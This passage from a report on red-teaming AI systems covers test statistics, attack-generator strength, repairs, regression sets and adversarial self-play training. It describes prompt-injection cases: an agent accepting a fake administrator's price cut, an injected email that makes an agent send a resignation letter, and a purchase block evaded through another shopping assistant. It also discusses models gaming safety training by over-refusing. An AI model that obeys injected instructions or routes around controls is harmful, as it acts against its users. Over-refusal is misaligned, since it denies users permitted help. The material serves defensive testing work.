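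The method assumes that real queries come from the same source as the test queries and that attackers don't adapt. Later work shows how much the first assumption matters. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) applied the forecast to toxic prompts from real conversations and measured how likely each model was to begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. Such errors can occur when the test set lacks a rare kind of input, because trends in the known cases don't reveal it. The paper proposes training models to make their worst failures more predictable.

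*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates the probability of individual rare events from a model's internal activity. It presents this method as a complement to forecasting, since better estimates for single queries could improve the forecast.

If a language model handles the first part of the bank's payment calls, the bank can run each scenario several hundred times and examine the riskiest results. This could show that a scenario that hasn't yet caused a failure will cause one when thousands of customers call. It wouldn't measure the risk from a fraud unlike any of the scenarios, and the bank can't test an employee this way because the employee would remember the call.

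### Stronger attackers

A clean result also depends on how capable the attacking model is. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) reports that, across more than 600 pairings of attacking and target models, attacks succeeded much less often once the target was more capable than the attacker. A bank that tests a new model with last year's generator may therefore get a good result because the generator is weak.

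Results also go out of date even when the target stays the same. Anyone who predicted GPT-6 Astra's performance from GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on AISI's Zero Energy range would have been badly wrong. The bank's specification assumes the attacker uses generators that anyone can buy or download, so each new release changes what the attacker can do, even though the specification stays the same.

The bank should use the strongest generator that its threat model allows and that it can run safely, and report the generator's version and date with the result. Running several generators of increasing capability is also informative. If three successive versions succeed against 1, 3 and 9 percent of victims, the bank should expect the next one to do better still. A flat series is more reassuring but no guarantee, as Zero Energy shows. Panfilov and colleagues recommend retesting deployed systems whenever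 a much stronger open model comes out. They also expect human testers to become less effective as targets improve. If they are right, a clean result from human testers will be weaker evidence of safety than it is now.

### The charge of security theatre

Security theatre is a precaution that reassures people without making them much safer. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) argue in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that red teaming comes close to this when companies or governments offer it as the answer to every risk. They examined six exercises on models from companies such as Microsoft, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and found little agreement on what a red-team test should include.

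Many red-teaming exercises had a vague aim, such as finding "harmful" behaviour, in the hope of getting varied attacks, but the attacks were often narrow. With limited time, some testers kept attacking the same weak area because it gave quick results, so harder problems may have gone untested. Only half of the exercises led to published examples of harmful behaviour, and no standard specified what a company should disclose. A US executive order mentioned red teaming eight times but did not say who should take part, what they should look for or what should happen to their findings.

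The criticism is fair, but it applies more to the claims people make for red teaming than to the practice. Feffer and colleagues accept that companies may use red teaming effectively in private, and they list questions for planning better exercises. People in the industry also accept part of the argument. In *How Red Teaming Goes Wrong in AI* (Bajema, 2024), Chris Meserole, who heads the industry group Frontier Model Forum, calls red teaming a "great starting point" but far from "a panacea".

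Kaur gives the best reply, which is that testers can calculate in advance which claims a test can establish. A tester needs 458 independent trials without a failure to raise the odds of a 0.5 percent failure rate, as against a 1 percent rate, tenfold. Doing the same for rates a hundred times lower takes 46,049 trials. Existing public test sets are large enough for the first comparison but far too small for the second. For the rarest failures, Kaur wants developers to rely on other evidence instead of enlarging the test. Kaur works for the research arm of a security company, which may benefit from demand for such tests, but the calculations are simple enough for anyone to check.

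This answers the objection to the method but not the objection to how companies use it. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with the exact numbers of failures and trials. Without those numbers, a reader can't calculate even the simplest limit.

A good way to tell a real test from theatre is to ask whether it could have had a bad result and what that result would have led to. The bank's payment test does fairly well by this standard. Assuming victims' outcomes are independent, a system that lost money for 10 in 100 victims would pass only about 1.5 percent of the time, and one that lost money for 5 in 100 would pass about 13 percent of the time. The bank also set its pass marks beforehand. The test would still be theatre if the bank would approve the system whatever the result.

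### Claims the bank could make

The table assumes independent victims and applies to the generators, customers and number of attempts in the test.

| Result | Claim it supports | Claim it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| One impostor opened an account, and a specialist confirmed it | The checks can fail against this attack | This is the bank's worst weakness, or a common one |
| None of 40 volunteers lost money | Fewer than 7.2 in 100 such victims would lose money, with 95 percent confidence | The true rate is below the pass mark of 2 in 100 |
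| Impostors opened accounts for 4 of 200 volunteers | Fewer than 5 in 100 such victims would have an account opened in their name, with 95 percent confidence | Fewer than 5 in 100 of next year's victims will |
| One week-long adversarial campaign found nothing | This adversary found no way in with this budget | No way in exists, or a stronger adversary would also fail |
| A new detector missed fewer fakes than the old one on the same recordings, with no more false alarms | The new detector did better on these recordings | It is better than a product that another company tested |
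| The detector flagged 3 of 100 genuine applicants | It met the bank's limit in this sample | Most of its alarms are right, which also depends on how many applicants are impostors |

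## Repairing the weakness and testing again

Suppose an impostor opened an account in the bank's test and a specialist confirmed it. The bank now has to reproduce the failure, find its cause, choose a repair and test again. If it goes straight to the repair, it may block only the attack its testers found and leave the underlying weakness unfixed.

### From a confirmed failure to a repair

Testers need to know how often an attack works before they can tell whether a repair has stopped it. If an attack works on 10 percent of attempts, ten attempts will all fail about 35 percent of the time even without a repair. Testers would need to make 29 attempts to bring the chance of them all failing without a repair below 5 percent.

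To find the cause, the team changes one thing at a time. It can play the same fake through another phone, or show it to another reviewer. If the detector catches the fake on every phone but one, that phone's camera or compression is probably the cause. If the detector flagged the video and the reviewer let it through, retraining the detector won't help.

| Repair | When it suits | What can go wrong |
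|---|---|---|
| Retrain the monitor | The monitor misses a type of fake that it could learn to recognise | It improves only on fakes like those in its training |
| Change the procedure | Staff ignored an alarm, or nobody could have recognised the fake | Staff skip the new step, or it delays genuine customers |
| Remove the exposed function | The possible loss is large and the other repairs are unreliable | Customers lose a service, or attackers find another route to it |

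A test at OpenAI's office shows why a repair should address the cause of a weakness. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models. They set it against an AI agent that ran a vending machine and took messages from customers. GPT-Red posed as an administrator and got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50. The agent's mistake was to accept a claim of identity in the text of a message. OpenAI could train the agent to be more suspicious, but a more direct repair would be for ordinary software to check the sender's account before any price change.

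Researchers at the security company Zenity also favour fixed barriers over letting a model decide whether an action is safe, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Browser Flaw Could Let Hackers Spam Your WhatsApp Contacts*. But one of their experiments shows how a barrier can fail. They manipulated ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser with a built-in agent, into putting a tablet in a user's Amazon basket. OpenAI's controls stopped the agent from buying it, so the researchers had the agent ask Amazon's shopping assistant to buy it, and the assistant did. A bank that blocks large payments until an employee calls the number on file should likewise check how easily an impostor can change that number.

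### The regression set

A regression set is a collection of tests that a team reruns after each change to check that old faults haven't come back. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, recommends combining tests of the system's main tasks with failures the team has already seen. When testers find a new attack that works, they turn it into a repeatable case and add it to the set. The team reruns the set whenever the model, its instructions or the documents it relies on change. The bank should also rerun it after a change to the detector, the threshold or the staff procedure.

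Tests should also be rerun when a function moves to another product. Atlas stopped working on 9 August 2026, and OpenAI has since brought the browser's ability to operate websites to a Chrome extension (International Business Times' *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT for Chrome So It Can Read Your Tabs*). OpenAI says the protections it added to Atlas carry over to its new app, but only rerunning the old attacks on that app would confirm this.

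Passing the set shows little more than that the old failures are fixed. The developers knew these cases when they made the repair, so the results don't show how the target handles undiscovered attacks. Zhou also warns that static sets become stale as models and their uses change.

Even on old cases, a system can appear to improve when nothing has been repaired. Suppose a language model fails each of 100 scenarios 20 percent of the time. One run produces about 20 failures, which the team adds to its regression set. If the team reruns those 20 without repairing anything, only about four will fail, and the other 16 will look fixed. To avoid this mistake, the team should run both the old and new versions several times on each case.

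### Training the generator and the target against each other

Adversarial training teaches a target to resist attacks that currently defeat it. OpenAI used it to protect the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email or a web page. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacking model trained by reinforcement learning. This model drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which shows how the browser agent would respond, including its private reasoning. The attacking model revises the draft several times before submitting it.

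In one case, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent followed the email's instructions and sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. OpenAI then trained new versions of the agent, focusing on attacks that still worked, and used the records to improve its monitoring and other safeguards outside the model. It released a retrained version to all Atlas users in December 2025 but published no measured gains at the time.

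GPT-Red extends this approach with self-play, in which the generator and the targets train at the same time. Each round works as follows:

1. The program picks a task, a target and a place where an outsider could plausibly plant text, such as one email.
2. The generator tries drafts on the target and submits its best attack.
3. Automatic checks reject any attack that breaks the threat model, and the generator earns nothing for it.
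4. The target reads the attack and continues with its task.
5. The generator earns a reward if the attack works. The target earns one for resisting the attack and finishing its original task. Training then updates both.

OpenAI trained GPT-Red against its models up to GPT-5.5, then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. OpenAI's summary of the work, *GPT‑Red* (2026), reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05 percent of GPT-Red's direct injections, which arrive in the user's own message. On OpenAI's hardest test of this kind, it fails a sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. It also resists more than 97 percent of attacks in several tests involving browsing and developer tools.

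*TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also trains the judge. It starts the generator, target and judge from the same open model and trains them in turn. The generator earns rewards for attacks that work on several models, and loses some of the reward if an attack resembles its earlier successes. The target scores −1 for an unsafe answer, 0 for a plain refusal and 1 for an answer that is both safe and helpful. The judge learns from the majority verdict of several other models.

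The largest generator's success rate against Qwen3-8B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, rose from 22 to 68 percent. The success rate of attacks on the largest target fell from 31.5 to 4.6 percent on one public test and from 13.9 to 4.4 percent on another. These tests are better evidence than the target's record against its own training partner. The smaller judges remained weak. The middle-sized one improved from 55 to 64 percent accuracy but still misjudged about a third of the test cases. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that a closed loop can amplify a judge's errors.

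### Learning one generator's style

A target trained against one attack generator can learn to recognise that generator's patterns without learning to resist the attack itself. GPT-5.6's near-perfect score against GPT-Red's direct injections is therefore weak evidence that it would resist other attackers. Wallace and colleagues also tested the model on attacks, tasks and an area of use that they had kept out of its training. It resisted between just over half and 89 percent of these attacks, depending on the test. Familiarity with GPT-Red explains at most part of the gap between these results and the near-perfect score, because some of the attacks were chosen for their strength and scoring errors kept some results below 100 percent.

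After correcting one scoring error, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack in a collection that human testers wrote in 2025. But the testers did not write those attacks for GPT-5.6, so the collection is more like a regression set than a new attempt to break the model.

Testers should check a retrained safety system against attacks from a generator that wasn't used in the retraining. Holding back some of the old generator's attacks isn't enough, because they share the style of the attacks the system was retrained on. Deepfake detectors need the same test, because in DF26 the benefit of retraining on one new generator's fakes didn't carry over to all the other generators.

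### False alarms that nobody counts

A target can also become safer by refusing more requests. If its training included no harmless requests, a target that refused everything would earn the maximum reward. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) therefore mixes in harmless requests and rewards helpful answers to them.

Such rewards discourage false alarms but don't show how often they occur. OpenAI says it tested GPT-5.6 for excessive refusals and that the model's gains didn't come from rejecting legitimate requests, but it gives no figures. Tan and colleagues found little change in their target's scores in mathematics, science and coding. Questions in those subjects rarely look suspicious, so the scores don't establish whether the target now refuses more harmless requests.

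The bank should run every version of the detector on a fixed set of harmless cases that nobody uses for training. The set should include both the awkward cases in its specification and ordinary ones.

More false alarms can cancel out the benefit of a better detector. In the earlier payment-call example, the bank stopped about 56 percent of impostors. Suppose retraining raised the share of cloned voices that the software flags from 96 to 98 percent, but extra false alarms led employees to believe only 65 percent of the alarms they noticed, down from 80 percent. The bank would then stop only 46 percent of impostors.

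### A contest that becomes too narrow

The generator and target can both keep improving while the attacks cover only a few types. This risk is greater when one model plays both roles. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) warns that sharing a model can make attacks less varied or lead the attacker to stop writing harmful ones.

Separate models don't remove the problem. When Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against a single target, it often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training it against many targets with different strengths encouraged it to look for each one's weakness. Bullwinkel and colleagues also trained separate models, but their generator's attacks still became less varied, and two recent techniques meant to prevent this didn't solve the problem.

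Tan and colleagues measured the effect by removing parts of their method. The table shows how varied the generator's attacks were and how often they worked on two models.

| Training | Variety, from 0 to 1 | Success on Nemotron Nano 8B | Success on Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.588 | 85.4% | 6.6% |
| No penalty for repetition | 0.514 | 90.9% | 6.0% |
| Target and judge don't train | 0.156 | 95.1% | 2.8% |
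| Neither | 0.004 | 98.2% | 0.2% |

The generator that scored best on Nemotron Nano, the weaker model, was almost useless against Llama. A team that tested only on Nemotron Nano would therefore have chosen the worst of the four methods for finding new weaknesses. The full method did better on Llama. Tan and colleagues call its success rate "high" on both models, but on Llama it was only 6.6 percent.

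Fresh human attackers can show whether the contest has become too narrow. They should know the threat model but not the attacks the loop has already produced, because seeing those would steer them towards the same ideas. In a replica of a public contest, GPT-Red succeeded in 84 percent of scenarios and people in 13 percent, so people are a poor substitute for it when a team needs many attacks. But the scenarios were set in advance, and Wallace and colleagues note that people may find situations or kinds of attack that GPT-Red never considers. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used over 700,000 hours of processor time to search automatically for jailbreaks that work on many requests, and it still employed human experts and outside testers.

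Outside researchers at Zenity got the Atlas agent to message all of a user's WhatsApp contacts and reported the problem to OpenAI in January 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Could hackers use AI agents to spam your WhatsApp contacts?*. Atlas had the strongest protections of the browser tools they tested, but its filters covered only threats written in English (Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning*). A generator that wrote only in English would never have revealed this gap. OpenAI says it fixed the problem with an update in 2026. Press accounts don't establish whether Zenity attacked the December version, so the case doesn't prove that the retraining failed.

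### The bank's retest

In this example, with invented figures, the bank's detector missed 20 percent of fakes from generator A, so the supplier retrained it on A's output. The retraining didn't use generator B, which is newer. The bank runs the old and retrained detectors on the same recordings. It then uses separate recordings to set a new threshold for the retrained detector, so that this detector still flags 3 percent of genuine applicants.

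| | Old detector | Retrained, old threshold | Retrained, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fakes missed, generator A | 20% | 2% | 5% |
| Fakes missed, held-out generator B | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Genuine applicants flagged | 3% | 6% | 3% |

At the old threshold, the retrained detector misses fewer fakes from both generators but flags twice as many genuine applicants, which exceeds the bank's limit of 3 in 100. With 100,000 applications, 100 of them fake, the bank would have about 3,000 more false alarms, which would take 500 hours to review at ten minutes each. If all 100 fakes came from generator B, the bank would catch only five more of them.

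At the new threshold, the detector still misses far fewer of A's fakes than before, so it has learned to recognise them. It is no better on B than the old detector, and its apparent gain there came from raising more alarms.

The bank should reject the retrained detector at the old threshold. It can reasonably use the detector at the new threshold, where it catches more of A's fakes without turning away more customers. But the bank should record the weakness as open, because criminals can also use B. If attempts are independent, an impostor who gets past the detector 21 percent of the time has about a 51 percent chance of getting past it at least once in three attempts.

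Until the detector improves, the bank needs a check that doesn't depend on recognising a fake. For example, it could require a small transfer from an existing account in the applicant's name during the 24 hours before the new account becomes usable. An impostor would then also need access to the victim's other bank account. Genuine applicants without another account would have to visit a branch, and the bank must count them towards its limit of 3 in 100. If counting them would exceed the limit, the bank should suspend account opening by selfie video until it has a repair that works.

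Zhou advises organisations to decide beforehand which results will block a release or require further review. The bank should set those rules before the retest and name someone who can enforce them, because the supplier will point to the fall from 20 to 2 percent. It should also ask the supplier to retrain the detector on several generators. If these include generator B, the bank will need a different held-out generator for the next retest.
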